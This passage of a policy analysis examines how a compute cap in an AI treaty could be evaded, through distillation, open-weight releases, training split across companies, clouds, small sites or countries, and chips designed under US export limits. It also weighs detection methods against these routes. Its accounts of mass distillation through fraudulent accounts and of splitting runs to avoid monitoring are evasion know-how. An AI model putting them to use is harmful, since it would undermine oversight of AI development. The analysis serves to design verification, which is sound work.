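Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the saving in compute is up to about tenfold, but they infer this mainly from the size of the models. Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT with 13 billion parameters, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. They then assume that a model a tenth of the size can be as capable as its teacher. A smaller student takes less compute to train, but its size is not evidence that it matches its teacher's capabilities.

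Their other figure comes from a better comparison. In data from MiniLLM, a 2023 study of distillation, the best distilled models matched ordinarily trained ones with 60% less compute. With that saving, distillation using 10^24 FLOP matches ordinary training using 2.5 × 10^24, far less than the 10^25 that a tenfold saving would imply.

More recent work also points to the lower end. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues for the view that distilling a comparable model from another's outputs takes the same order of magnitude of computing as pre-training one. That is compatible with a 60% saving but hardly with a tenfold one. Sakamoto and colleagues also replaced large parts of a small Qwen model with new components and distilled the original into the result. The copy had about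 as many parameters as the original but scored 36.8% on a broad knowledge test, against the original's 40.3%. Longer distillation closed some of the gap between them in predicting text.

These figures are for building a whole model, but reinforcement learning may allow larger savings. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent that learned from several specialised teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, then surpassed it. Later work on reusing trained agents found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the old agent and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. These ratios may not hold for language models, but they suggest that a student model can outperform its teacher.

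Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold or divide the threshold by the expected saving whenever a developer uses distillation. Under a cap, the first remedy would ban every student of gpt-oss-120B, however small, which is the same problem as with inherited compute. The second would lower the cap for students to 10^23 FLOP, using the tenfold estimate of the saving. If the MiniLLM figure is right, lowering it to 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough, and a cap of 10^23 would ban some students weaker than models that others may lawfully train from scratch.

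They also worry about a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the smaller student. Under a cap, training that teacher is already illegal, so the developer is hiding a violation. There is no such offence if the teacher is foreign or predates the treaty.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies already accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the success of the cheap R1 model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised the issue again in a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee.

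Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It acknowledged that distillation is a normal technique that laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reported that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

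On 8 September, the FBI and two other US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days later Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic linked the exchanges to one campaign because more than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning.

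On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. The Chinese Foreign Ministry credited China's AI progress to "self-reliance" and objected to politicising trade and technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Huang Zhenxin had denied rumours of distillation the day before Kratsios spoke, and said K3's gains came from Moonshot's own architecture. A colleague, Randy Xia, joked that the company must have set a world record, since by his dates Fable and K3 were released only 15 days apart (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

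Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims about K3. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for undercutting the companies that pay for frontier research, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

Xia's reply counts against the claim that Moonshot copied a whole model from Fable in two weeks, but less against the claim that Moonshot added a short stage of training on Fable's outputs, which needs very little compute. If the average exchange is 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens. Training once on those tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take about 9 × 10^22, roughly a day's work for 1,000 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes.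 Both figures are within MIRI's limit on post-training. If exchanges were ten times as long, the larger campaign would exceed that limit but stay under the main cap.

None of this establishes what Moonshot did. The accusers rely largely on account records that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has long favoured export restrictions on China. But a treaty that counted a teacher's compute would need findings on this kind of question. Those findings are harder to reach when the teacher's weights are public, because a developer can run it on its own chips and leave no record with anyone else. MIRI's draft requires developers to show inspectors all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors might then be able to tell that a machine wrote a data set of 150 billion tokens, but they might not be able to tell which machine.

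### Releases from outside the treaty

A country outside a treaty can train a model above the cap and publish its weights. MIRI's draft forbids each party to conduct or permit training above the limits, but downloading weights isn't training. A party could therefore use the model unchanged or modify it with up to 10^23 FLOP at a time. Scher and colleagues aim to prevent the original training through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed if necessary by sanctions or stronger measures. Once the weights are public, these measures can only deter further releases.

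How much a party gains by waiting depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The gap can be small for particular tasks. Li reports that K3 was the first open model to top Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on coding web interfaces. For overall ability, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Because Chinese companies publish some of their best models, a developer might wait roughly that long for an open equivalent.

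The wait would be longer if China joined the treaty too. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would then need perhaps a couple of years. Suppose that the best closed models today represent 10^26 FLOP of training compute and that a country outside the treaty releases an equally capable one in two years. At the threefold yearly rate of progress, a party that obeyed a 10^24 cap would by then have the equivalent of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the foreign model would still represent about eleven times as much compute. The lag could also grow if the leaders stop, because followers would have less to learn from the leaders' papers and products, and perhaps from their models' outputs.

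Parties could also publish models for each other's benefit. If only new compute counted, a company in one country could train a model to just under 10^24 FLOP and release it, a company in another could add as much again, and the first could then train it for a third round. The chain would look much like ordinary open collaboration. Under MIRI's limit, each later round adds at most 10^23 FLOP, so doubling the original compute would take ten more rounds. Publication also gives the model to every rival at the same time, which discourages this approach. A government that wanted to give one ally an advantage would do better to transfer the weights privately.

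The months before a treaty takes effect look more dangerous. A state that expects a cap has good reason to let its companies train models far above it and publish them before the treaty applies. The post-training limit would then restrict changes to those models, but not their use. A standstill on large training runs from the date of signature would leave less time to do this.

### Duties on publishers and locked weights

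Since published weights can't be recalled, any duty on the publisher has to apply before release. The mildest duty would be to declare the compute used, the models the developer started from and any teacher models. This would supply the figures missing from a cumulative count of compute. Voluntary disclosure has been patchy, which suggests that developers won't provide these figures unless required to. A treaty could also forbid parties to publish existing closed models that exceed the cap. This would keep others from building on the largest stock of existing training compute, but it would also prevent the outside auditing and research that open weights allow. Neither duty would bind countries outside the treaty.

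Publishers might instead make their models hard to modify. Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple tested a method that exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each intermediate result as it goes, but a computer training it must store or recompute those results to work out the corrections. The researchers replaced certain blocks of the model with chains of about 140 to 150 thin layers that perform nearly the same function. This slows the model modestly for ordinary users, while anyone who fine-tunes it must store or recompute many more intermediate results.

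The best result from fine-tuning the locked version of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters took 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked version needed to match it. The locked version also needed eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so the total compute was at least 4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4 times as high. It never reached the unlocked version's best result. At that ratio, using MIRI's post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP on a locked model would achieve only what 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP does on an ordinary one, though nobody knows whether the ratio holds for models hundreds of times larger.

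The lock hinders harmless fine-tuning as much as any other kind, and the locked model lost a few points on several tests. Sakamoto and colleagues say it can't stop anyone with the budget to pre-train or distil a comparable model. An opponent without that budget could reverse the lock for roughly what the publisher spent applying it. One reversal would be enough, because the opponent could then publish the unlocked weights for everyone else.

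## Dividing computing work among companies, sites and countries

Inspectors can count cumulative compute correctly only if they know which runs belong together. This is easy when one developer does all the work in one data centre and keeps records of it. If several companies each do part of the work, inspectors have to find out who owns or directs them. If a developer uses many small sites, inspectors need evidence that the sites exchange data. If the work crosses borders, they need to know where the chips are.

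### Companies and contractors

Suppose several companies divide the five runs described earlier, each of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which together train one model on 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent company does the first run, and two of its subsidiaries do the second and third. The parent pays a contractor for the fourth and then publishes the weights. An independent company downloads them and does the fifth run for its own purposes. Whether anyone has exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP depends on which runs the treaty adds together.

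| Runs the rule adds together | Runs included | Total FLOP | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of one legal entity | 1 | 8 × 10^23 | No |
| Those of affiliates (companies that control one another or share an owner) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Those of affiliates and their contractors | 1 to 4 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Every run in the model's history | 1 to 5 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |

Adding up only the runs of a single legal entity is nearly worthless, because registering another company costs very little. Adding up every run in the model's history would be too strict, because it would ban most further work on large open models such as gpt-oss-120B.

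The subsidiary's run and the independent company's run are technically the same, since each company loads existing weights and trains them further. The runs differ only in who owns each company and the terms on which it got the weights. A treaty therefore has to take those facts into account to avoid restricting ordinary work on open models.

Ownership is a matter of degree, so treaty drafters have to choose either a percentage or a looser test of control. US export rules for chip buyers require the same choice. A fixed percentage encourages companies to hold stakes just below it. Contractors are even harder to cover, because they may share no owner with the client. It would probably be better to count a training run toward the limit of whoever ordered it and keeps the resulting weights.

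The cap in MIRI's draft covers any training run, whoever conducts it, so it doesn't depend on whether companies are affiliates. Each party must enforce it on every entity in its jurisdiction. The draft doesn't define when one run ends and the next begins, but inspectors would have a good argument against the second, third and fourth runs. If pre-training is still going on, all the runs are parts of one training run and together exceed 10^24. If pre-training has finished, the later runs are post-training, and each exceeds the separate limit of 10^23.

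The inspectors would also have better evidence than company records, because the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after any run that needs approval. If the second run starts from the same billions of numbers that the first one ended with, the two are connected, whatever the companies say about each other. This check works only for runs that somebody has declared.

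### Cloud accounts and customer identification

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers instead of owning them. If a developer uses several accounts or providers, each provider may have a record of only part of the work.

The usual answer is customer identification, which banks call "know your customer". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a provider checks who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. It also describes Egan and Heim's proposal that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. The review notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over other providers or jurisdictions.

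The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. BIS, the department's export-control agency, said the rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers would have to keep track of all their customers but verify only the foreign ones' identities. They would also have to report certain transactions involving large models that someone could use for cyberattacks.

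A cloud provider can know each customer's name without knowing which customers work for the same developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, advises inspectors to assume that all of a provider's customers may be working for a single actor. This assumption is sensible when designing verification against a hostile state, but it can't serve as a counting rule because the combined work of every customer at a large provider would exceed almost any cap.

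### Seferis and Fist's detection method

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed detecting work split across several accounts, providers or clusters as an unsolved problem. Seferis and Fist offer a detailed solution in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). They build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposed that cloud providers keep records for regulators.

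For their method, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. They also assume that providers know who their customers are and can record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data. Providers are assumed to report large jobs and the customers behind them to one another or to a central regulator, using identification numbers instead of names. The last assumption is that developers want a new model within about 18 months, because a rival's newer model would otherwise overtake it. Seferis and Fist therefore count the method as a success if it stretches training to three years or more, even if the developer eventually finishes.

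Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the records and could identify customers without much new work. Reporting to a common regulator would be harder, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on one.

The provider first sorts jobs into three groups. A job is training if the customer declares it so, or if its total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines all reach set thresholds. An undeclared job that reaches only one or two of the thresholds is "potentially training". The provider ignores all other jobs.

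For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first of these values, total operations, at about 10^24. A provider that ignored all jobs below 10^26 would miss every piece of a divided run, because each piece is below the limit by design. With the lower value, a developer would have to divide the run into more than a hundred pieces to keep each one under it, and some pieces might still attract attention through their speed or bandwidth. The values for speed and bandwidth don't need the same reduction, because speed and bandwidth don't add up across jobs as total operations do.

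The provider then adds up each customer's suspect jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The provider flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,100 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes.

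Seferis and Fist also argue that a developer can't defeat the sorting by disguising a training job. The developer can add irrelevant activity but can't remove the operations that the training needs, so a job that exceeds the values will still exceed them.

Seferis and Fist support all this with argument rather than experiment, and they report no error rates. Others have since measured the accuracy of the sorting step. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy but did worse on some disguised jobs. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, which would mean about 300 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary jobs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reached 97% accuracy using physical signals that an inspector can record without the operator's help. Neither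 result covers the later step, in which the provider decides which jobs form one training effort.

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. They think this is tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, so inspectors would have few customers to visit. That is reasonable for a limit of 10^26, such as California's, but the method is much less suited to MIRI's cap of 10^24. The same margin would put the sorting value at 10^22, and the three-year speed test would flag a customer with about 11 H100s. Far more than ten providers could host training at that scale, and a great many ordinary customers would look suspicious.

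A bigger weakness is that the method starts from one customer's identity and adds up that customer's jobs. For jobs that run at the same time, the provider also checks whether they exchange data. For jobs that run one after another, which Seferis and Fist consider the most practical way to split a run, the only link required is that the same customer ordered them. If two companies with no visible connection each do a stage, the method provides no basis for adding their work together. Someone must first establish that the companies are under common control, and the method includes no procedure for doing so.

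As written, the algorithm counts only jobs that are running or that a customer has booked, so treaty drafters would have to specify how long finished jobs stay in the count. Three years would fit the delay that Seferis and Fist aim for. The method also relies on the provider to keep honest records about another party. Some large developers run their own data centres, and a government may control both the provider and the developer. In either case, the records come from the party under suspicion.

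### Ball's objection to published thresholds

Dean Ball, the critic of Moonshot quoted earlier, thinks customer identification would be self-defeating. He makes the case in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. Checking every customer of every data centre would be a great burden, so lawmakers exempt small data centres, usually defining "small" by an amount of compute. Ball argues that this gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so". They need only divide the run so that no single facility reaches the threshold.

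He is right about any rule that applies to each facility separately. A treaty can't solve the problem by keeping the number secret, because every party has to apply it. Lowering the identification threshold to a hundredth of the cap, as in Seferis and Fist's sorting step, helps even though that number is also public, because the developer then has to cut the work into smaller pieces. That means more contracts, more records and more people who know about it. Providers could also report customers who behave oddly, however little computing they use, as banks do with suspicious activity reports.

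So the strength of the objection depends on how easily developers can divide a training run. Ball didn't know whether anyone could split training across data centres with different owners, how many facilities could take part or how far apart they could be. But he expected progress, because almost everyone in the field would benefit from it. Large companies are short of electricity at any one site, universities have only a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers have to work around export controls.

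### Many small sites

MIRI's draft requires parties to register every "covered chip cluster", a group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues count chips as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The third condition aggregates chips across sites. It sets no maximum distance or minimum speed, so chips in two rooms on different continents become one cluster once they work on the same run.

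The draft also forbids parties from breaking up clusters to avoid registration or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A developer that trains one model across many unregistered sites is therefore in breach, even if each site is small enough not to need registration. The developer has to hide the connection between the sites, and inspectors have to prove that the sites exchange data.

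Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to be noticeable. Copies of a model that train in parallel have to share their updates, and at frontier scale even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be large and would recur at regular intervals. They concede that their method would fail if the parts could train with almost no exchange, for example as separate experts that the developer combines at the end. The experiments they knew of when they wrote used models of no more than a billion parameters on four servers.

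In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a simulation study published by MIRI in May 2026, Rahman finds that sites too small for any proposed register could together exceed every existing or proposed compute limit, though at higher cost and, at the largest scales, with less capability per operation. He also considers monitoring internet traffic almost useless for finding these sites. A cloud provider can measure the data that enters and leaves a customer's machines, but a private site on an ordinary internet connection has no such observer, so his view conflicts with Seferis and Fist less than it seems to.

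Rahman's ratings of possible countermeasures are his own judgments, not outputs of the simulation.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
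| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. None of them depends on intercepting the data traffic itself, and none rates above medium against a state, the kind of opponent of most concern for a treaty.

A registry works because divided training is inefficient and needs more chips in total. If inspectors can account for most of the world's chips, few remain for such a project. MIRI's draft tracks new chips from the factory and registers existing clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't register existing chips in smaller groups, which are the ones a developer would use. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it because they don't expect many to be unaccounted for, and they ask parties only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Rahman's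 results suggest they should reconsider registering every chip.

Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. Such offers reach company employees far more easily than people who work for a foreign government.

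Inspections have a similar advantage, since evidence from one site can expose the others. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. But in MIRI's draft, the Executive Council must approve such inspections. If its usual consensus rule applies, either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

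Earlier proposals measured clusters only by computing speed, so a site with slower chips and a lot of memory could hold a large model and stay unregistered. To prevent this, Rahman recommends a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and MIRI's current draft includes it. A developer could still divide the work under this limit, but Rahman estimates that it would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

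Hardware purchases also provide evidence, but they are much more useful for detecting violations of high limits than of low ones. Rahman estimates that the necessary hardware costs about $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $1.6 million for 10^24. A private company's unexplained purchase of $3.8 billion in chips would be hard for financial investigators to miss, while a purchase of $1.6 million would look like ordinary business.

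The loss of capability follows the same pattern. Rahman's central estimate is that a divided training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one that a single data centre could train with a fifth of that compute. At 10^24 FLOP there is almost no loss. Heim and Koessler point out that avoiding a threshold makes a developer's model less capable. That loss therefore still offers some protection at California's threshold, but hardly any at MIRI's.

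These figures are uncertain, especially the high ones. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half of MIRI's cap. Rahman bases his estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training at once. He extrapolates from these to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. It is also unclear how to convert a loss of quality into an amount of compute, which could make divided training look better or worse than it is but doesn't affect the cost estimates.

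Rahman also assumes, in the developer's favour, that it has enough fresh text to train on, that its machines finish each step together, and that it can keep going for up to two years, although the risk of discovery grows with time. He thinks even six months would be enough to pass the limits, and considers that general finding solid. The finding is best supported at 10^24, only about twice what Covenant-72B has already reached.

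### Several countries

When work crosses borders, the location of the chips determines which government has to report it. Suppose the developer does its first run in one member state, its second in another and its third in a country outside the treaty. If the governments didn't share their records, each would record 8 × 10^23 FLOP and see no breach.

MIRI's draft handles work divided between member countries well, because both governments must report to the same technical body before the runs begin. Parties must also update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A treaty without a central body would need some other way for governments to compare their figures.

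Nobody reports the third training run. The draft treaty obliges each party to control entities "within its jurisdiction", which may not cover a subsidiary that a company sets up in a non-member country, even if the parent directs everything it does. Drafters could close this gap by requiring parties to stop their own companies from ordering or financing such training abroad. Inspectors would then need to know who owns the foreign company as well as where its chips are.

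In time, chips may supply some of this evidence. In one location check that Rahman recommends, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. That will often be enough to identify the country, but not to show whether two groups of chips share a building. According to Rahman, many chips already in use can't support such checks. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that after some years of development, engineers could add security features to existing chips in one to two years.

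Renting chips complicates regulation because the customer and the chips can be in different countries. US export controls already have this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company can lawfully rent advanced chips that an American supplier could not ship to it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

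Foreign customers are less of a problem for a training cap than for export controls. Export controls are meant to keep chips from particular users, and renting defeats that purpose. A cap applies to the training itself, so inspectors at the data centre can stop a run wherever the customer is. Scher and colleagues would therefore let non-members rent chips in member states under monitoring, though they mention a ban as an option. Member states would still need common identification rules, so that they can tell when the same customer is renting in several of them.

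Chips inside non-member countries are much harder to deal with. The draft's export controls limit these countries' future supply but leave the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a developer with a site of that size in a non-member country would not need to divide the work.

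## Chips designed to fall under export-control limits

Since October 2022, the United States has used numerical limits, similar to a compute cap, to decide which AI chips suppliers may sell to China without a licence. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed chips to stay under the first limits. The government then changed the limits, restricted a chip that complied with the new ones, and later allowed sales of a far more powerful chip. These controls apply to chips rather than training runs, and one country can change them alone, but they show how a firm with a lot of money at stake responds to a published limit.

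### A limit with two conditions

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

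Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so they have to wait when the links between them are slow. The export controls applied only to chips with both high processing power and fast links, so they did not cover chips that were powerful on their own but hard to combine.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. The Express Tribune reports that the Commerce Department restricted the chip before publishing the rule, and that Nvidia disclosed the restriction in late August 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that the restriction put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales that Nvidia was then expecting from China.

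Nvidia responded with the A800. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* describes a distributor's specification in which the chip appears compatible with the A100 but has links of 400 gigabytes a second. If its processing power was unchanged, the A800 still exceeded the 4,800 threshold, but its slower links exempted it. The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia said the A800 could not be. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, also with links below 600.

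When a limit applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a designer can avoid it by reducing whichever feature matters less to customers. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and kept the processing power that customers wanted.

Nvidia also moved faster than the government. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time the rule came out, but BIS took a year to revise the rule. At $400 million a quarter, a year of sales comes to $1.6 billion, probably an underestimate because demand for AI chips rose steeply in 2023. BIS consulted its industry advisers, but not the public, before publishing the first version. It later explained that even a six-month delay before the rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The haste may have been justified, but outsiders had no chance to point out the weakness of the link test in advance.

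BIS could correct the rule on its own, but under a treaty, the country whose companies benefit from a gap might have to agree before the parties could close it.

### Performance density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had learned that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A processing score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, became enough by itself to require a licence. The new rule covered the A800 and H800 without any finding about Nvidia's motives.

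If the rules limit only each chip's processing power, buyers can still combine many smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips going to China, the two figures worked together as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
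| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification and review |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification and review |
| Any lower combination | | None under these limits |

Suppose a chip has a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. If its maker splits the design into three chips, each has a score of 1,600 and a third of the area. The density is still 6, so all three need licences. To sell chips of that power freely, the maker would have to reduce the density to below 3.2. The three chips would then need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon together, nearly twice the original area, for the same total processing power. Larger chips cost more to make, so the rule makes splitting more expensive.

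The density limit doesn't stop splitting altogether. If the maker divides the same design into four chips, each scores 1,200, below the floor of 1,600, and is exempt at any density. The buyer then has to link more chips, which makes training harder. A lower floor would discourage splitting further but would bring more ordinary chips under control. Even with the floor at 1,600, BIS had to exempt chips below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. That test depends partly on how the seller describes its product.

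Under the notification tier, an exporter tells BIS about a planned sale, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to decide whether it can go ahead without a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the new limit but go against the rule's original intention. A firm that stays just below the top limit is still exposed to review, as it is in the approval band below MIRI's cap, and has to stay well below the limit to avoid review.

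### The H20 and the letter of April 2025

Nvidia then developed the H20 for the Chinese market under the revised limits (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). To avoid both the licence and the notification tier, a chip of this kind needed a score below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the H20 had less than a sixth of its processing power. Nvidia gave up much more performance with the H20 than it had with the A800, but BIS no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast links.

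In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The published limits had not changed, and the chip still complied with them. US export rules let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence by telling a company that a particular export poses an unacceptable risk. BIS has kept this power in its newest chip rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

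A letter takes effect faster than a revised rule because officials don't have to find a general formula that covers the chip but spares harmless products. It doesn't help them notice the problem sooner, and the 2023 limits had been in force for about 17 months when the letter arrived.

The letter's immediate cost to Nvidia was a $5.5 billion charge. China had previously provided at least a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue. The letter also made the published limits less useful for planning, since a company designing its next chip had to guess which compliant products officials would later restrict. Chip designers commit money long before their first sale, so this uncertainty can be costly even if officials never send a second letter. It may also discourage them from designing right up to a limit, which is an advantage if the limit measures the danger poorly.

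The US government lifted its restriction on the H20 within a few months. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the government cleared the same chip for China about half a year before it allowed sales of the H200, which dates the reversal to around the middle of 2025.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a processing score of about 16,000, roughly the same as the H100's and more than three times the 4,800 limit. Less than eight months earlier, the government had restricted a chip that scored below 2,400.

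| Chip | Figures | Limits at the time | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992; links of 600 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Licence required |
| A800 | 4,992; links of 400 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Free to sell until the 2023 revision |
| H800 | About 16,000, if equal to the H100; links below 600 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Free to sell until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | Below 2,400; density below 3.2 | 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Free to sell until the April 2025 letter; cleared again in mid-2025 |
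| H200 | About 16,000 | 4,800 | Licences available case by case from January 2026 |

BIS wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including that chips had to be independently tested in the United States and that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. The US government also collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

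The earlier limits applied to each chip separately, so a Chinese company could buy seven H20s in place of one H100, then seven more, without reaching any threshold. The performance-density limit made this more expensive but did not cap the total. The quantity condition does, but its cap is tied to American sales, so it rises when those sales do and has no fixed relation to the amount of computing power that would be dangerous.

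The licences did not lead to steady trade. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips were licensed for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February that Nvidia had yet to earn any revenue from the licences and didn't know whether Beijing would admit the chips. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received a delivery. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

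Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

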